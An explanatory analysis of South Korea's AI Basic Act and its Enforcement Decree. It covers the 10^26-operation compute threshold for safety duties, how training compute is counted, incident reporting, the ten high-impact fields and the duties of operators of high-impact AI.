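# South Korea's AI Basic Act: the compute threshold and the high-impact category

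## The Act, its decree and who enforces them

The AI Basic Act is South Korea's general statute on artificial intelligence. The National Assembly passed it on 26 December 2024, the government promulgated it on 21 January 2025 as Law No. 20676, and it took effect on 22 January 2026. English-language writers also call it the AI Framework Act. *Framework Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence and Establishment of Trust*, a translation from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, uses "framework act" to follow Korean legal-translation guidelines and notes that "basic act" is more literal.

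Under Article 1, the Act aims to protect human rights and dignity and to strengthen national competitiveness. More of the text is about competitiveness. In the amended version that the Korea Legislation Research Institute (2026) publishes, seventeen articles deal with developing AI technology and industry, and six (Articles 31 to 36) put duties on businesses. The Act does not ban any AI practice outright.

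The Act places heavier duties on some businesses, based on two tests. The first is how much computation was used to train a system. The second is the field in which people use the system and how far it may affect life, physical safety or fundamental rights. The Ministry of Science and ICT drafts the detailed rules for both tests, advises companies on them and enforces them.

### Four layers of rules

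A company needs to read both the Act and its Enforcement Decree to determine whether it is covered. Article 32 of the Act, for example, places safety duties on systems whose training computation reaches a "standard prescribed by Presidential Decree", and the Enforcement Decree sets that standard at 10^26 operations. The ministry drafts the Decree and the President signs it. The Decree also sets out how operators must label AI output, how they ask the ministry to confirm a system's status, what an impact assessment contains and how large a foreign company must be before it needs a representative in Korea. Article 2 of the Act lists ten fields of high-impact AI and allows the Decree to add more.

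Ministerial notices rank below the Decree, and how binding they are varies by article. In the translation of the main articles in *Emulating Brussels but Recalibrating in Seoul* (Park, 2026), Article 32 requires the Minister to publish the methods by which operators carry out their safety duties and report on them. Article 34, on high-impact AI, has the Minister publish the details of the required measures but only "recommend" that operators comply. Operators must therefore take the measures Article 34 requires, but they don't have to follow the ministry's detailed version of them.

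Guidelines form the lowest layer. The ministry has issued five, and gave the drafting to agencies and institutes with some expertise in each subject:

- the National Information Society Agency, on deciding what counts as high-impact AI
- the Telecommunications Technology Association, on the duties of high-impact operators and, in a separate text, on transparency
- the AI Safety Institute, on the safety of systems above the compute figure
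- the Korea Information Society Development Institute, on impact assessment

Guidelines do not bind the courts. Park, a law professor at Seoul National University who also sits on the presidential AI council and has long criticised the Act, thinks the ministry's guideline misreads the statute on who counts as an operator, and a judge could agree. *South Korea's AI Basic Act*, published by the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, calls both the Decree and the guidelines "interpretive rather than legally binding". This is correct for the guidelines but too sweeping for the Decree, because Article 32 has no working threshold without it.

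### Operators, users and affected persons

The Act regulates only AI business operators, which Article 2 divides into those who develop and provide AI and those who offer products or services using AI that a developer provides. Shin & Kim's *인공지능 기본법과 콘텐츠 산업* (2026), a Korean law firm's newsletter on the Act and the content industry, gives examples. Naver and OpenAI are developers, while Wrtn Technologies, which runs a writing service on top of AI models, is the second type of operator. Someone who only makes a video with OpenAI's Sora and publishes it as their own content is a user, not an operator.

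Under the Act, a user is whoever receives an AI product or service, which may be a company. An affected person is anyone the system's output affects, whether or not they use the system. Park gives the example of hiring software that one firm develops, a second resells and a third buys to screen job candidates. On the ministry's reading, the developer and the reseller are operators, the hiring company is a user and the candidate is an affected person. This reading was not obvious from the statute. Future of Privacy Forum's *South Korea’s New AI Framework Act*, written before the ministry issued its guidelines, took the two types of operator to be developers and deployers. It counted businesses that use AI systems in their work as deployers, which would make the hiring company an operator.

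The distinction between users and affected persons matters because most of the duties are owed to users. Two articles cover affected persons. Article 35 deals with impact assessments, and Article 3, according to the law firm DLA Piper's country guide *Artificial Intelligence in South Korea*, gives them a right to ask for an explanation of an AI system's output where that is technically and reasonably feasible.

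The Act reaches conduct abroad that affects the Korean market or users in Korea. It exempts AI that serves only national defence or security.

### Three groups of duties

Article 31, on transparency, requires businesses to tell users in advance if a product or service uses high-impact AI or generative AI (systems that produce text, sound, images or video by imitating the structure of their input data). They must also label generative AI output as AI-generated. Sound, images and video that people could mistake for the real thing need a notice that users can clearly recognise, though an artistic work may display it in a way that does not spoil the work.

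The Decree allows the advance notice to appear in a contract, in a manual, on packaging or on a screen. The labelling rules depend on whether content leaves the service. Park reports that a logo in the interface is enough for material that stays inside a chatbot or app. Material that users download or share needs either a mark that people can perceive or a machine-readable mark accompanied by at least one visible or audible notice. Only a mark that people can perceive is acceptable for realistic fakes.

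Article 32 covers safety and applies to AI systems according to their training compute, the total number of operations used to train them. The statute's term for this is "cumulative amount of computation for learning". Training compute is measured in FLOPs, or floating-point operations, each of which is a single arithmetic step such as multiplying two numbers. (FLOPS, with a capital S, usually means operations per second and measures a machine's speed.) A chip performing 10^15 operations a second would take about 3,200 years to reach 10^26 operations, and ten thousand such chips running without a pause would take just under four months.

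Developers whose systems reach that figure and meet two further conditions in the Decree must identify, assess and reduce risks throughout the system's life, set up a way to monitor and respond to safety incidents, and send the results to the Minister. These systems are usually called high-performance AI or frontier AI.

Articles 33 to 35 govern high-impact AI. Before providing a system, an operator must check whether it is high-impact, and may ask the ministry to confirm. If it is, Article 34 requires a risk management plan, a plan for protecting users, human oversight, and records of what the operator did. It also requires a plan for explaining, as far as is technically feasible, the system's results, the main criteria behind them and an outline of the training data. Under Article 35, operators "shall endeavor" to assess the effect on fundamental rights in advance, which is a weaker duty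 than those in Article 34. Operators have a commercial incentive to do the assessment, because state bodies must give priority to products that have been assessed.

One product can fall under all three groups. A large general-purpose model may be subject to transparency requirements because it is generative and to safety requirements because of its training compute, and a loan-screening service built on it may also be subject to the high-impact requirements.

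Foreign operators with no address or office in Korea must also appoint a domestic representative under Article 36. According to the International Trade Administration's *South Korea AI Basic Act*, a US government briefing for exporters, the duty applies to operators with more than 1 trillion won in total annual revenue, more than 10 billion won in revenue from AI services, or a daily average of more than one million users in Korea over the last three months of the year. A past fine for disobeying a ministry order can also trigger the duty.

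### From the 2021 bill to the 2026 amendments

The government put an AI statute on its agenda in December 2019. Members of the National Assembly introduced a bill on 1 July 2021, one of eleven during that Assembly, and a subcommittee approved a combined text on 14 February 2023. Park recounts that the ministry wanted the law to state a principle of "allow first, regulate later". Civic groups opposed the principle, and the National Human Rights Commission recommended deleting it in August 2023. The combined text lapsed when the Assembly's term ended in 2024.

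The next Assembly started over with nineteen bills, according to both Park and Shin & Kim's *National Assembly passes the AI Basic Act* (2024); the Future of Privacy Forum counts twenty. A subcommittee took up the bills on 21 November 2024. At that meeting, according to Asia Business Daily's *'Investigation Authority to Minister of Science and ICT' Clause Processed*, the ministry added the article that lets it investigate operators. The full committee merged the bills on 26 November. During this process, "high-risk AI" was renamed "high-impact AI" and the "allow first" principle was dropped. On 17 December the chair of the Legislation and Judiciary Committee argued for passing the bill as it stood and fixing any gaps by amendment later. The plenary vote took place nine days later.

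When the Act passed, the Ministry of Science and ICT (2024) promised a year of preparation before it applied, and much of that year was spent on the subordinate rules. About 80 experts joined a task force. A bill introduced in April 2025 to postpone the Act by three years failed to win support in committee. The ministry released drafts of the Decree, notices and guidelines on 17 September 2025, then held a formal 40-day consultation on the Decree from 12 November to 22 December, as reported in Asia Business Daily's *Enforcement Decree of AI Basic Act Open for Public Comment*. The President signed the Decree (No. 36053) on 21 January 2026, and it took effect with the Act the next day, so companies had the final text for one day before it applied to them.

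By then the Assembly had already amended the Act. Law No. 21311, promulgated on 20 January 2026, took effect partly at once and partly on 21 July, together with a revised Decree (No. 36506). MLex's *South Korea approves revised enforcement decree for Basic AI Act* (2026) lists the revisions to the Decree, which concern public procurement of AI, help for groups that find AI hard to use or afford, venture funding for startups, and AI research institutes. None changes the compute threshold or adds a high-impact field. The amended Act makes one change to the high-impact rules, requiring impact assessments to take account of the characteristics of those vulnerable groups.

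### Orders, fines and the grace period

The Minister of Science and ICT enforces the Act. Other regulators remain responsible for their own fields, as the Personal Information Protection Commission is for personal data and the Fair Trade Commission is for competition.

Under Article 40, the Minister may open an investigation after learning of a possible breach or receiving a complaint. Officials can inspect a business on site and demand its records. If they find a breach, the Minister may order the operator to stop the conduct or correct it. Article 43 allows fines of up to 30 million won (roughly 20,000 US dollars) on only three grounds: failing to give users advance notice, failing to appoint a domestic representative, and disobeying an order. Based on DLA Piper's account of the two articles, they apply to the duties as follows.

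| Duty | Article | Consequence of a breach |
|---|---|---|
| Tell users in advance about generative or high-impact AI | 31(1) | Direct fine |
| Appoint a domestic representative | 36 | Direct fine |
| Label generative output and realistic fakes | 31(2), 31(3) | Order first; fine only for ignoring it |
| Manage risks above the compute figure and report the results | 32(1), 32(2) | Order first; fine only for ignoring it |
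| Take safety and trust measures for high-impact AI | 34(1) | Order first; fine only for ignoring it |
| Check in advance whether AI is high-impact | 33(1) | Neither order nor fine |
| Assess the impact on fundamental rights | 35(1) | Neither order nor fine |

Only formal breaches therefore lead directly to a fine. A developer could train a system using far more than 10^26 operations, assess none of its risks, and owe nothing until it defied an order. A company is also not fined for the error itself if it wrongly decides that its system is not high-impact, but it could still face an order under Article 34 and a fine under Article 31 if the ministry disagrees.

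For a large company, 30 million won is trivial, and an order to suspend a service would hurt far more. Small companies have worried about the investigation itself. In 2025, Asia Business Daily's *Government to Ease 'Fact-Finding Investigation' Clause in AI Basic Act* reported a warning that a single investigation could cripple a startup. It also reported that the government was considering adding exceptions to the Decree.

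In November 2025 the Ministry of Science and ICT announced a grace period of at least one year for fines, and by the time the Act took effect on 22 January 2026, the grace period also covered investigations. It does not apply to cases of serious harm, such as loss of life or violations of human rights. Operators have been bound by their duties under the Act since it took effect, and the ministry runs a help desk for those unsure what their duties are. The grace period will last until at least late January 2027.

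## The compute track: safety duties above 10^26 operations

Article 32 of the Act leaves the compute threshold to the Decree. Paragraph 1 requires operators whose systems reach the threshold to manage risks and respond to incidents. Paragraph 2 requires them to submit the results to the Minister, and paragraph 3 leaves the methods to a ministerial notice.

The Act specifies what to count but not how large the count has to be. Paragraph 1 contains no other test, but the Decree adds two.

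### Three tests in Article 24

Article 24 of the Decree contains the figure of 10^26 operations. According to Shin & Kim's *AI Basic Act Update* (2026), a system has to meet three conditions before the safety duties apply:

- its training used at least 10^26 floating-point operations in total (the compute test)
- it applies cutting-edge AI technology (the technology test)
- it is likely to have a widespread and significant impact on fundamental rights (the impact test)

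Shin & Kim shorten the last condition, which also covers human life and physical safety in BSA's *Recommendations on Draft Notice to Implement Article 32 of AI Basic Act* (2026). BSA, the Business Software Alliance, is a trade association whose members include Microsoft and OpenAI, so some members may have to carry out these duties.

A system that fails any one of the three tests is outside Article 32. The ZDNet Korea news article *프런티어 AI, 규제 틀 안으로…안전관리 의무화 확산* (김, 2026) listed the same tests in November, four months after the revised Decree took effect.

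The compute figure is therefore a minimum requirement. Article 32 imposes no duties for a system below it, however dangerous, and may impose none for a system above it. For example, a studio might use 2 × 10^26 operations to train a model that only paints backgrounds for animated films. The model would pass the compute test and perhaps the technology test, but it's hard to see how it could endanger anyone's life or rights on a large scale.

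The technology test compares a system with whatever else exists at the time, so the result can change even if the system doesn't. A model may be among the most advanced in the world when its developer releases it and well behind two years later, while millions of people still use it. Article 32 imposes the duties over the whole life cycle, which suggests that they would still apply, but a developer could argue from the wording of the Decree that they lapse.

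The impact test resembles the Act's definition of high-impact AI, which also concerns effects on life, physical safety and fundamental rights. That definition covers only AI used in listed fields. Article 24 has no such list, but it requires an impact that is widespread as well as significant. A loan-screening tool at one small bank could seriously harm the people it wrongly rejects without having a widespread impact.

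Developers must first judge for themselves whether Article 32's safety duties apply to their AI. Article 33 lets operators ask the ministry to confirm whether their AI is high-impact, but Article 32 has no equivalent procedure.

### How the extra tests entered the Decree

The ministry published its first draft of the Decree on 8 September 2025. Drafts of two notices and five guidelines followed on 17 September, according to Bae, Kim & Lee's *Publication of Draft Public Notices and Guidelines Under the Framework Act* (2025). The extra tests seem to have first appeared in one of the notices. *South Korean Ministry of Science and ICT Issues Package of Regulations*, a summary of the September drafts by the US law firm Baker Botts, describes a safety notice that combined the 10^26 figure with "additional risk-based criteria for frontier systems".

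Accounts of the draft Decree mention only the compute threshold. *South Korea's AI Basic Act: Seeking Balance Between Industry Innovation and Social Risk* (Seungmin Helen Lee, 2026), a paper for the Stimson Center, a US think tank, describes the September version this way. Cooley, another US law firm, does the same for the version that the ministry released for formal consultation. Article 24 of the final Decree of January 2026 includes all three conditions.

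So the ministry probably moved the two qualitative tests up from the notice into the Decree between the autumn and January. The evidence isn't conclusive, because commentators on Article 32 often omit these tests even when they know about them. BSA, for example, lists all three conditions and then, a page later, says that any AI above 10^26 is in scope.

The drafts may also have used the criteria differently. Baker Botts describes systems above 10^26 "or otherwise designated as frontier/high-risk". If "or" is accurate, the ministry first intended the criteria to cover additional systems that didn't exceed the threshold, whereas the final text uses them to exempt some that do. But the same summary also refers to "both" a compute threshold and risk criteria, which is closer to the final rule.

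Lee writes that the Decree introduced the term "high-performance AI", while Cooley attributes it to the ministry's notice announcing the draft Decree. It is probably a label from the ministry's explanatory material and not a defined term of the Decree. The Act defines high-impact AI and generative AI but not high-performance AI, and the Korea Legislation Research Institute translates the heading of Article 32 as simply "Obligation to ensure AI safety". Lawyers would also probably use a defined term consistently, but Shin & Kim use both "high-performance AI" and "large-scale AI" for the same systems in one newsletter, and Park writes of "frontier AI". Andrew Eichen, who wrote the IAPP article on the Act, applies the label only to systems that meet all three conditions, while Financial News (2026) applies it to any system above the compute figure. No duty depends on the label, so a company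 should check its system against the three conditions instead.

### Counting the operations

For a language model, a common rule of thumb gives the training compute as

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the model's adjustable numbers, and tokens are the fragments of text it learns from. Processing one token takes about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. Then calculating how to adjust the parameters takes about four more.

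Take a model with 400 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens:

6 × (4 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 3.6 × 10^25

This is a little over a third of the threshold, so Article 32 doesn't apply and the other two tests don't matter. Now take a model with one trillion parameters and 20 trillion tokens:

6 × 10^12 × (2 × 10^13) = 1.2 × 10^26

This model exceeds the compute threshold by a fifth. The calculation assumes that every parameter is used for every token, but many large models use only some of their parameters for each token, and the rule counts only those. If the trillion-parameter model used 100 billion parameters per token, its training compute would be 1.2 × 10^25 operations, far below the threshold. A model's advertised parameter count is therefore a poor guide to whether the safety duties apply to it.

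Suppose the model does use all of its parameters, and the developer offers it to the public as a general assistant. If it is one of the strongest models available, it meets the technology test. If millions of people ask it for medical and financial advice, it very likely meets the impact test too, in which case Article 32 applies.

If the developer instead spends the same compute on a weather-forecasting model, the technology test may be easy to meet. The impact test is harder to apply, because the forecasts are harmless on most days but a missed typhoon could lead to deaths across a region. The answer might depend on whether the national weather service relies on the model or a few hobbyists do.

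The rule of thumb covers the main training run, but other computation may also count. Under Article 3(2) of the ministry's draft safety notice, on which BSA commented in August 2026, the count includes "any training-related computation, including data pre-processing and fine-tuning" (further training on a smaller set of data). Operators may leave out computation that did not contribute substantially to improving the AI's capabilities.

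On this wording, reinforcement learning after the main run should count, since it is training and it improves the model. A failed run that the developer abandoned should not count, nor should computation spent answering users' questions, which isn't training. It is harder to say whether computation counts when a developer uses one large model to write training data for another. That could be data pre-processing, and it can take a lot of computation. BSA complains that the draft does not define "substantial contribution". This matters most to developers close to the threshold, who could fall above or below it depending on what they leave out.

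Baker Botts reports that the ministry's draft guideline offered three ways to measure compute: a theoretical estimate, an empirical or statistical estimate, and a count from hardware logs. The rule of thumb above is a theoretical estimate. A count from logs multiplies the number of chips by their sustained speed and the time they ran. For example, 20,000 chips that each sustain 4 × 10^14 operations a second perform a total of 8 × 10^18 a second and reach 1.2 × 10^26 after about 174 days.

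Speed is part of that calculation, but the Act's threshold is a total number of operations, so it makes no difference whether a developer performs them in a month or a year. Eichen mistakenly gives the threshold as 10^26 floating-point operations "per second", and Lee makes the same mistake. No system would come anywhere near that rate, which would take a hundred billion chips running at 10^15 operations per second each.

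### Who is responsible for a modified model

Article 32 places its duties on AI business operators, a class that includes companies building services on other people's models. Chambers' *A Blueprint for AI Governance* paraphrases the article as covering operators "using" AI systems above the threshold. The ministry's guideline is narrower. Eichen explains that it holds the developer that trained the system responsible, not a company that only uses the system to provide a service, though a court could read the Act differently.

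A company that uses someone else's system can still become responsible by modifying it substantially. Eichen gives the guideline's examples:

- retraining a third or more of the parameters (Eichen writes "retaining", which is almost certainly a slip, as keeping parameters modifies nothing)
- fine-tuning that changes the system's scope or risks
- changing the architecture
- integrating the system with high-impact AI
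- changing the deployment environment in a way that expands the system's use

The last two need no further training, so a company could take on duties under Article 32 by connecting a very large model to a hospital's diagnostic software.

The draft notice takes a similar approach. Under Article 3(1), an operator that substantially modifies an AI so that it falls under Article 32 takes on all of the duties. BSA objects that this company would have to assess risks from the original training without access to the training data, the architecture or the original test results. The original developer would have no duties, because its model was below the threshold. BSA wants the ministry to limit the modifying company's duties to the risks that its own changes create.

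The objection is fair, but fine-tuning will rarely push a model over the compute threshold, because the model would have to be very close to it already. The 400-billion-parameter model above would need another 6.4 × 10^25 operations to reach it. By the same rule of thumb, that is about 27 trillion more training tokens, nearly twice as many as in the original run. Fine-tuning it on 10 billion tokens would add 2.4 × 10^22 operations, less than a thousandth of what the developer had already used.

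BSA's argument is stronger when a model already exceeds 10^26 operations but meets the impact test only after another company puts it to a riskier use. That company adds little or no compute, yet it becomes responsible for a system whose training it can't inspect.

A related problem is whether the duties should apply to AI systems or to models. Article 32 refers to AI systems, which the Act defines, in CSET's translation, as systems that infer results such as predictions, recommendations and decisions. BSA would prefer the duties to apply to models. One language model may be used in hundreds of systems, including translation apps and chatbots, and all of them inherit its training compute. If the duties apply to each system separately, the ministry could receive hundreds of overlapping assessments of one model. BSA's proposal suits the compute test, since the compute is used to train the model,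 but it suits the impact test less well, because the harm a model can do depends partly on the system around it and the people who use it.

### Managing risks and reporting the results

Developers had a guideline on these duties when the Act took effect, but the notice that Article 32 calls for was still a draft seven months later. BSA asked the ministry to delay the notice until a working group the ministry set up in March 2026 had finished reviewing the Act. The duties come from the Act and apply with or without the notice.

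The guideline explains how developers should "identify, assess and mitigate" risks. According to Eichen, they look for systemic risks, errors, bias, security weaknesses and possible misuse. They draw on research, past incidents and red-team testing, in which people deliberately try to make a system fail or misbehave. They then assess how severe, likely, frequent and manageable each risk is. Assessors should come from several disciplines and be independent of the development, business and marketing teams.

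The developer then ranks the risks and chooses measures against them. Plans for more serious risks must meet stricter approval requirements. Once the measures are in place, the developer repeats the assessment to see whether they worked.

The developer must define in advance what counts as an incident and watch continuously for incidents and early warning signs. It needs a dedicated response team that is independent of internal business interests and can call on outside experts. It must also write procedures for each stage of a response and train everyone involved in the system's life cycle to follow them.

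The deadlines changed between the draft notice of September 2025, which Baker Botts summarised, and the guideline that Eichen describes.

| Event | Draft notice, September 2025 | Guideline, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| The system meets the criteria | Submit results within three months | Submit results within three months |
| A change raises the risk, or a new risk comes to light | Submit again within one month | Submit again within one month |
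| A safety incident occurs | Report a serious incident within seven days | Report within 24 hours, describe the first response within seven days and the resolution within 15 days |
| Time passes without any of these | Submit every year | Update the risk assessment every quarter |

Foreign developers that must have a domestic representative submit their results through that representative, according to Shin & Kim.

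The August 2026 draft notice has the same three incident deadlines as the guideline. The Korean version of BSA's comments makes clear that the seven-day and 15-day deadlines both run from the date of the first report. The last report must give the incident's cause, the scale of the harm, the follow-up measures and a plan to prevent a recurrence. BSA considers 15 days too short to analyse the cause properly and would replace the limit with "as soon as practicable".

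The guideline and the draft notice define a safety incident differently. The guideline defines it as an event with a significant impact on life, safety, fundamental rights or public safety, such as harmful or illegal output, unintended exposure of personal data or loss of control over a system. Under Article 2(4) of the draft notice, an incident occurs when, because of a malfunction or similar cause, "a risk is actually realized" or serious harm to public safety arises. "Risk" here concerns the infringement of a person's life, body or fundamental rights, and the word "serious" applies only to public safety.

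Read literally, the draft notice sets no minimum severity for harm to an individual's rights. South Korea's constitution protects privacy, property and reputation, among other rights. If a bug in a chatbot revealed one customer's address to another, the developer might have to tell the ministry within 24 hours.

BSA first says it is clear that only incidents above a high threshold of severity count, but then warns that the draft would make companies report minor errors such as inaccurate output. The warning fits the draft's wording better. BSA adds that companies might respond by assessing fewer risks, so that fewer events would qualify as incidents. It proposes limiting reports to specified harms such as death, serious physical injury and major property damage. That would be easier to apply, but BSA's examples omit violations of fundamental rights, which are among the harms that bring a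 system under Article 32.

When the 24 hours begin is also in dispute. The draft refers to the operator becoming aware of the incident. BSA wants the deadline to run from confirmation, because a company may first suspect an incident, then have good reason to believe it happened, and only later confirm it. This would spare the ministry some false alarms, but it would also let a company delay its report by investigating slowly.

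## The high-impact track: ten fields and a test of significance

Under Article 2(4) of the Act, an AI system is high-impact if it is used in one of ten listed fields and could have a significant effect. Because the test depends on use and not on training, a small program that cost almost nothing to train can qualify.

### The ten fields

Park divides the fields into those where AI mainly affects safety and those where it mainly affects rights. In CSET's translation of the Act, the safety fields are:

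- the supply of energy
- the production of drinking water
- the development and use of medical devices, including digital ones
- the safe management and operation of nuclear materials and facilities
- the main operation and management of vehicles, transport facilities and transport systems

The rights fields are:

- systems for providing and using health care
- the analysis of biometric data, such as faces and fingerprints, for criminal investigations or arrests
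- judgments that significantly affect a person's rights and obligations, such as hiring and loan assessments
- decisions by public bodies that affect the public, such as who qualifies for a service and what they pay
- the assessment of pupils in early childhood, primary and secondary education

Older statutes define the scope of most of these entries. The supply of energy, for instance, has the same meaning as in the Energy Act, so a company can look up whether its business counts. The entry on hiring and loans doesn't rely on an older statute and mentions hiring and loans only as examples. In *'고영향 AI'라는 낯선 이름* (정, 2026), a column on the news site iNews24, the lawyer Lee Geun-woo argues that staff appraisals, promotions and insurance underwriting could fall under it too. University admissions might also fall under it, since the entry on education covers only schooling up to the secondary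 level.

The field depends on how the AI is used, not on the industry of the company using it. In Lee Geun-woo's example, a car-parts maker screens job applicants with AI, so the AI falls in the hiring field. But under the ministry's interpretation, the duties belong to the software's supplier.

A final clause in Article 2(4) lets the Decree add other fields that significantly affect life, physical safety or basic rights. The government has added none so far. *How to Screen for High-Impact AI in Korea* (2026), a compliance guide last checked against the law on 23 August, still lists the original ten. Removing a field would take an amendment to the Act.

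### Significance

To decide whether a system is high-impact, operators first check whether it is in a listed field and then judge whether its effects are significant. The ministry published a guideline on this decision on 22 January 2026 and revised it a week later, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Ministry of Science and ICT adopted guideline on standards and examples* (2026). For judging significance, Lee Geun-woo lists the scope and severity of the risk, how often it arises, what happens if the system malfunctions, and how much a person actually intervenes.

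A system can score high on one factor and low on another. A program that controls a water-treatment plant might fail once in ten years but harm a whole city, while a loan model might wrongly refuse someone every day. Both could be significant, the first because the harm is severe and the second because it is frequent.

Operators have no formula for combining the factors. *AI Basic Act Guideline Commentary Series (3)* (2025), a newsletter by the law firm Bae, Kim & Lee summarising the ministry's draft, explains that operators should use measurements where they can but not rely on them entirely. They should consider how essential the threatened right or interest is and how much the AI increases the risk to it.

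The draft also allowed operators to consider a system's benefits and whether society accepts it, which is strange in a test of significance. A diagnostic system that saves many patients and fatally misdiagnoses a few has a significant effect on life. Its benefits are a good reason to allow it, but not to classify it as low-impact.

The second stage matters because AI tools in the same field can affect people very differently. Suppose a company uses two AI tools on job applications. One corrects typing errors, and the other scores and ranks the applicants. Both are in the hiring field. If the first tool misses an error, the applicant's chances barely change. If the ranking tool misjudges an applicant, they may lose the job without anyone reading their application. Lee Geun-woo, who gives these two examples, concludes that the ranking tool in effect decides who fails.

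The tool can reject applicants by itself even if, as the vendor might reply, a person always makes the final decision. If 1,000 people apply and the recruiter reads only the 50 top-ranked applications, the tool alone has rejected the other 950 people. Lee Geun-woo thinks a human signature will rarely help if the person signing simply copies the ranking. A system that gives the reviewer only an "approve" button may even make things worse for the company, because it leaves a record that the review was a formality.

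### How the guideline narrows the fields

The case is harder if a recruiter reads all 1,000 applications and treats the scores as one factor among several. The final guideline matters here because it covers much less than the Act's list of fields. Park writes that the ministry narrowed it in response to concerns about overlap with other regulations, and he summarises the result as follows:

| Field in the Act | What the guideline covers |
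|---|---|
| Energy and drinking water | Fully automated supply |
| Health care | Services in which medical professionals cannot actively intervene |
| Medical devices | Devices in the highest risk class, Class 4 |
| Nuclear materials and facilities | Certain nuclear facilities |
| Biometric data in criminal cases | Certain uses in investigations or arrests |
| Hiring | Fully automated hiring |
| Loans | Certain types of loan review that AI significantly affects |
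| Transport | Self-driving cars at Level 4 or above, self-navigating ships and aircraft, trains, and certain facilities and systems |
| Decisions by public bodies | Eligibility, ranking and costs in certain fully automated public services |
| Pupil assessment | Level tests, student records and exams in primary and secondary schools |

A Level 4 car can drive itself without a person ready to take over, at least in some areas or conditions.

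Article 2(4) doesn't mention full automation. On Park's summary, the ranking tool would not be high-impact if a recruiter read every application. The same might be true if the recruiter read only 50, although Lee Geun-woo's argument suggests otherwise. The guideline's wording for loans is closer to Lee's view, since AI has to affect the review significantly but doesn't have to carry it out alone. A vendor can't safely rely on the narrower reading for hiring, because a judge could apply the Act's wording instead.

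Park reports that, according to the ministry, hardly any AI uses other than Level 4 cars currently meet the definition of high-impact AI, and the rules are meant for future risks. The ministry's guideline takes most present-day hiring and energy systems out of the category, although the ministry couldn't have removed those fields from the list by decree.

The focus on automation also means that the duty to arrange human oversight applies mainly to systems that run without much human involvement. Article 34 imposes this duty on operators of high-impact AI, but a system may not count as high-impact if the company keeps a person closely involved. For example, a recruiter's careful reading of applications might keep a ranking tool out of the category. Article 33 requires the vendor to check whether the tool is high-impact before providing it, but doesn't require anyone to check a year later whether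 the recruiter still reads the applications.

### Checking a system and asking the ministry

Article 33 allows the Minister to set up an expert committee to advise on operators' requests for confirmation. The ministry opened an online service for these requests on the day the Act took effect. According to Lee Geun-woo, under the instructions operators should do their own review first and apply only if they still need confirmation. Applicants attach an overview of the product and its training data. A reply takes considerable time and the ministry can extend the period, so companies have to allow for this when planning a launch. The ministry's help desk gives free advice sooner but won't decide whether a system is high-impact.

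Under the ministry's guideline on operator duties, *고영향 인공지능 사업자 책무 가이드라인* (2026), an operator that already considers its system high-impact can carry out the duties without applying.

Operators that reach the opposite conclusion have more reason to be careful. Lee Geun-woo advises them to write down which AI they checked, which field they compared it with and why they found its impact insignificant. Otherwise they can't prove that they did the review. *How to Screen for High-Impact AI in Korea* recommends recording who is affected, how severe and likely the harm is, and whether it is reversible. Reversibility would matter for the ranking tool, since a company that wrongly rejects an applicant has usually given the job to someone else.

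### The five operator duties

If the vendor of the ranking tool decides that it is high-impact, Article 34 requires five measures. The ministry divides the work between the developer of the AI and the company that offers a product or service using it, though one company can be both. Park explains this division in detail.

| Measure | Developer | Company offering a product or service |
|---|---|---|
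| Risk management plan | Identify, assess and handle risks; organise staff for this | The same |
| Explanation plan | Prepare the grounds for the AI's results and an overview of the training data | Write the plan and carry it out |
| User protection plan | Manage data, design the algorithm, test, monitor, act on feedback, guarantee users' rights | Manage data, test, monitor, act on feedback |
| Human oversight | Decide when and how people intervene, inspect regularly, train people | The same |
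| Documentation | Record the measures and keep the records | The same |

The risk management plan has to cover the system's whole life cycle, and the operator must review and update it periodically. The operator-duty guideline allows small companies to give the work to existing staff, but recommends that those staff be independent of the development team.

An operator must explain a result in detail if it seriously affects a user's rights, but a general description of the system is enough for minor results. For the ranking tool, the vendor might explain that the score depends mainly on relevant experience and qualifications, and describe the past applications used to train the tool. Users must also have a way to object to a decision. The operator might respond by having an expert review the decision, or by using the system's logs to explain how it reached the result. But the user of a ranking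 tool is normally the hiring company, not the applicant.

Human oversight can involve constant or occasional intervention, and the operator chooses between them according to the risk. The operator must make clear when the responsible person should step in and give that person the authority to do so.

Park objects that these duties are much the same in every field. He thinks that when a system affects rights, the company using it should have a person take part in each decision. When a system affects safety, he would have the developer supervise it and step in during an emergency. Software in a power grid, for example, may have to react faster than anyone could approve each action. He also thinks explanations should differ. A rejected applicant needs to know the criteria, but safety standards, test procedures and incident logs are more useful for a train control system.

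Article 27 of the Decree adds some practical requirements. An operator must display the following at its premises or on its website, leaving out trade secrets:

- the main points of its risk management plan, including its policy and organisation
- the main points of its explanation plan
- its user protection plan
- the name and contact details of the person who oversees the AI

It must also keep the documents showing what it did for five years.

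Under the Decree, a reseller that offers the ranking tool without significantly changing it counts as having taken the first three measures in the table if the developer has already taken them. The reseller must still arrange human oversight and keep its own documents. It may ask the developer for the material it needs, but the developer only has to "endeavour" to cooperate. Lee Geun-woo therefore recommends that companies buying AI secure a contractual right to the developer's assessment and supporting documents.

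The list in Article 34 may also grow without an amendment to the Act, because its sixth item covers any further measures the presidential AI council adopts.

### The impact assessment

The ministry assigns the Article 35 assessment of fundamental rights to the company offering the product or service, not to the developer as such. That company might test whether the ranking tool gives similar scores to equally qualified men and women, and whether it relies on personal details it doesn't need.

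The ministry's guideline on impact assessment (2026) divides the work into preparation, assessment and follow-up, and includes a form with worked examples. According to Park, the ministry will revise the guideline when the EU issues its own template. Article 35 only requires companies to endeavour to carry out an assessment, so a company that started one and gave up because of the cost might not be in breach.

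The assessment must now take vulnerable groups into account. In May 2026 the ministry proposed that these groups include job seekers, women whose careers were interrupted, employees of small companies outside the capital region, and farmers and fishers, according to Shin & Kim's *AI 산업 육성 강화를 위한 AI기본법 시행령 개정안 입법예고* (2026).

This fits the ranking tool only by coincidence. The ministry included such groups because they may lack access to expensive, advanced AI services, not because employers use AI to screen them. A company could take the requirement seriously by making its application page easier to use, yet never check whether the ranking is fair.

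### Products that other laws already cover

Article 34(3) deals with overlapping regulation. If an operator has taken equivalent measures under another law, in the cases that the Decree specifies, it counts as having taken the measures in Article 34. Park lists the products and facilities that benefit:

- digital medical products
- nuclear power facilities
- self-driving cars
- self-navigating ships

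The exemption may cover all or only some of the operator duties, and it applies only if the operator complies with the relevant sectoral law. The system remains high-impact. Its operator must still tell users in advance that it uses high-impact AI and try to assess the system's effects on fundamental rights, because Article 34(3) refers only to the measures in Article 34.

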